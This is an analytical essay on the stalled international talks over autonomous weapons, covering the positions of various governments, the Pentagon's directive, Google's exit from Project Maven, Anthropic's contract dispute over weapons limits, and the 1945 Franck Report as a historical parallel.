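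The word "elaborate" matters less than the reaction to it implied. In 2019, at Russia's own suggestion, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. But its mandate specified a convention, while the new one specifies only an instrument. The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, because the group must now write the agreement itself and not just its elements. The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because opponents can now argue that the group has not been told to ban anything.

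### Why governments disagree

Russia argues that humanitarian law already covers weapons that use AI, and that nobody has made a convincing case for further limits. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, records the Russian delegate as saying that such weapons could even reduce harm. He accepted that human control was important but said each state should choose its own methods. If existing law already requires everything necessary, Russia would lose little by agreeing to a written list of those requirements. It may fear that others would interpret the list more strictly than the law. Turkey is open about that worry, and accepted the September report on the understanding that the word "must" creates no new duties and that the report is not a step towards a treaty.

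The United States said in September that experts needed more time, probably several years with more meetings in each. In November it proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Some unresolved questions are difficult, such as which software changes are big enough to need a legal review. Engineers may update a drone's software every week, and lawyers can't fully review the weapon that often. France, which is open to negotiations, also listed this question as unfinished work. But experts could settle such questions during negotiations. Norway pointed out that military and technical experts had met alongside the talks that led to the 2003 protocol.

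China welcomed the September report and said it supported developing new rules by consensus within the CCW. It did not ask for a binding treaty at that meeting. India wanted more time for discussion, warned against stigmatising new technology, and noted that countries face different threats.

European governments are divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven countries that led the push for a treaty. Norway also wanted negotiations, with a binding treaty as one aim. France said it could support negotiations but would work with any mandate that everyone accepted. Germany called for a "meaningful instrument". Britain wanted a way forward with broad support but did not demand a treaty. Singapore, which wrote a paper on the options with Belgium, France and Germany, gave the best reason for this caution when it said that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states that build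 the weapons stayed out.

Supporters of a treaty reply that waiting has not brought those states any closer. Austria said another round of discussion would solve nothing, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. The ICRC's delegate told the September meeting that the experts' old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". Brazil and Mexico regretted the cuts but thought the report was a good enough basis for negotiations. The supporters are probably right that more discussion alone won't change Russia's mind, but they haven't yet explained what would.

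### Routes outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They could negotiate a separate treaty among willing countries, like those on landmines and cluster munitions, or go through the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations and adopt the result.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, shows how a majority can get around a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained. China joined in 2020, but Russia never has. The United States signed and later withdrew its support. A treaty on autonomous weapons could easily end up the same way, joined by most countries but not by some of those with the largest armies.

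A majority of the parties can also call a conference on a new protocol under Article 8 of the convention, a route that has been little used. Panama mentioned this option in September, and by then 70 of the 128 parties had called for negotiations, five more than a majority requires. But the conference must adopt a protocol in the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus, so a single state might still be able to veto it.

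Moving the talks out of the CCW has drawbacks. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned that it would deepen divisions, and South Korea feared that competing sets of rules would undermine one another. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* notes that regional groups in Latin America and Africa have issued joint statements calling for regulation. These statements keep up pressure for regulation, but few of the countries involved build the weapons.

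Voluntary declarations have also lost support in the United States and China. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and both countries endorsed a separate call to action from a summit in The Hague. In 2026 both declined to sign an international agreement on military AI, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", since a less scrupulous enemy could exploit any limits they accepted. That explains why a government would hesitate to restrict its own weapons, but not why it would refuse a declaration it could abandon at any time. Governments may refuse because critics could quote even a voluntary promise against them.

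### China's narrow ban

In April 2018 China said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. This made it the only major military power to support any ban. Its position papers for the CCW, from 2018 and 2022, describe the weapons it has in mind. They have five features:

- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No person intervenes at any point in the attack.
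- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill without distinguishing between targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and can develop abilities beyond what people expected.

Analysts usually read this as a list of conditions that a weapon must meet all at once. On that reading, it covers almost nothing. A tank-hunting drone with an off switch does not meet the third condition. The Russian drones found in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so nobody could have recalled them, but they looked for particular kinds of target and there is no sign that they learned in flight. Any weapon that met the fourth condition would already be illegal, because humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore sign a ban with these conditions and keep every autonomous weapon it is known to have.

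The 2022 paper calls weapons outside this group acceptable if people can stop them and the user follows the law. France and many others support a similar division between prohibited and regulated weapons, so China's position could become the basis of a compromise. That would depend largely on whether China agreed that some of its five conditions are each enough to justify a ban. For example, a ban on every weapon that nobody can stop would be much broader than a ban on only those that also learn and kill indiscriminately.

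### The American directive under revision

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, a year before the CCW took up the subject, and replaced it with the current version in January 2023. Its rules on human judgement and senior review are internal policy, not law. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and a new administration can rewrite the directive.

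In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering an update to the 2023 text within 90 days. The deadline passed in September, and the government had not published a new version by the end of the month, according to 谭, who cites The Washington Post. The 2023 text stays in force until the Pentagon replaces it.

The Post also noticed that several provisions of the 2023 directive resembled those that American diplomats helped to delete in Geneva, including one on using human judgement to check autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Washington may accept such rules as long as it can change them alone, or the diplomats may have expected the new directive to drop them. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* points to the 2025 National Security Strategy, which includes a vow that America will dominate autonomous weapons and so suggests which way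 policy is moving. But Congress could limit how far a revision of the directive goes. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the ability to intervene and shut weapons down a legal requirement.

### What Trump and Xi said

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have also talked directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

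The accounts of the November meeting differ. Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went furthest, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

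Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since leaders often settle a principle in private and leave officials to write it down. But an army can't apply an unwritten promise, and nobody can say whether either side has broken it. The word "involved" is also vague. It covers both a person who approves a list of 1,000 targets and one who switches on a drone and leaves it unsupervised. Biden and Xi's 2024 promise about nuclear weapons was equally brief, but both governments included it in their own written accounts.

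The incident channel, a kind of hotline, could be more useful than the disputed promise because the two governments can use it without agreeing on what human control means.

### Google leaves Maven

Companies can refuse government work. Google was an early contractor on Project Maven and supplied software that recognised objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter stating that "Google should not be in the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. The company replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. The employees thought that better analysis of drone footage would inevitably help the military choose targets, and Maven's later history supports their view.

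In June 2018 Google said it would not renew its Maven contract when it ended the following year. It also published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. Maven continued with other contractors, and Palantir took over the main role. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security.

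The protest therefore changed who built Maven but did not change what it became, though the programme probably lost some time and talent. The protest also made the Pentagon worry about depending on a company whose staff might object, a worry that returned in a much bigger dispute eight years later.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude became part of Maven. But Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and he gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop both limits.

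Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, arguing that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

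The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier could not dictate how the armed forces operate. It argued that elected governments and the law should set the limits, and that commanders could not rely on a tool whose maker might object in the middle of a war. This is a serious argument, since few people would want an arms manufacturer to decide which wars its customers may fight, but it is weaker where the law sets no limits. No American statute forbids fully autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" would have included them, and the only official rule was a directive that the Pentagon could rewrite. Suppliers also know things about their products that buyers don't, and an engineer can say that a part is unsafe for some purpose without usurping the government's authority.

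About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After it passed, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for firms influenced by foreign enemies. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits. The war with Iran began the next day, with Claude still in use. LB.ua, summarising Washington Post reporting, said Claude helped identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though The New York Times reported that Claude does not create targets directly.

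Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's declaration, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second declaration, made under a different law, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while that case continued. Neither ruling decided whether a company may limit how a military uses its AI.

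The dispute shows that a company has more power when its product is hard to replace, since the military kept using Claude after the president had told it to stop. But that power shrinks as competitors catch up. A company's limits also apply only to its own models, so they could not have affected the software in a Russian attack drone.

### The Franck Report

Scientists had also tried to restrain the atomic bomb while they were building it. In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the US government a report on how to use the bomb. They argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in an uninhabited place. They warned that an unannounced attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race, because the United States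 could not keep the science secret for more than a few years.

A panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, considered the alternatives to using the bomb and concluded that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than two months after Franck's group signed its report. The group correctly predicted an arms race, but nobody can know whether a demonstration would have prevented it.

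Franck's group could only advise the government, which owned the bomb and by June 1945 no longer needed the scientists' consent. Google's employees could threaten to leave a company that wanted to keep them, and Anthropic could refuse to let others use technology it owned. AI companies and their staff therefore have more influence over a weapon than the atomic scientists had, but they also have competitors, which the Manhattan Project did not. The atomic scientists had more success after the war, when they lobbied Congress against military control of atomic energy. The law Congress passed in 1946 put a civilian commission in charge and applied to every laboratory and contractor in the country.
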